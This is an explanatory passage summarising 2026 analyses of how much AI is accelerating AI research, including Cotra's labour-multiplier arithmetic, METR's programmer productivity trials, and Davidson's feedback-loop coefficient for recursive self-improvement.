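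Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers must work to double the rate of AI progress. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Algorithms must then improve three times as fast, because 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. Testing algorithms also takes computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour (3²). Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Cotra estimates that researchers must work roughly ten times as fast, which is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

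If she is right, most of the gain in labour does not translate into better models, much as Amdahl's law would suggest, but the rest still doubles the pace of improvement. She warns that this could compound very quickly.

There is some reason to doubt the staff's own figure. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed they were faster. That result is out of date because the tools have improved enormously, but people may still misjudge their own speed. METR could not get reliable results from a new trial, partly because programmers refused to work without AI.

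The two sides differ most over what happens next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He thinks the doubling rules out the strictest claims about bottlenecks, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

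Davidson divides the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Multiplying the strengths of these stages gives *k*. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI supplies 3% more labour, each 1% increase in labour adds 0.5% to the total effort, and each 1% increase in effort improves AI by 0.6%. Then *k* is 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the loop fades because *k* is below 1. If each 1% increase in labour adds 0.6% to the total effort instead, *k* is 1.08 and progress accelerates even with a fixed supply of chips. If experiments have to wait for chips and that figure drops to 0.3%, *k* is 0.54. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has published measurements of all three stages.
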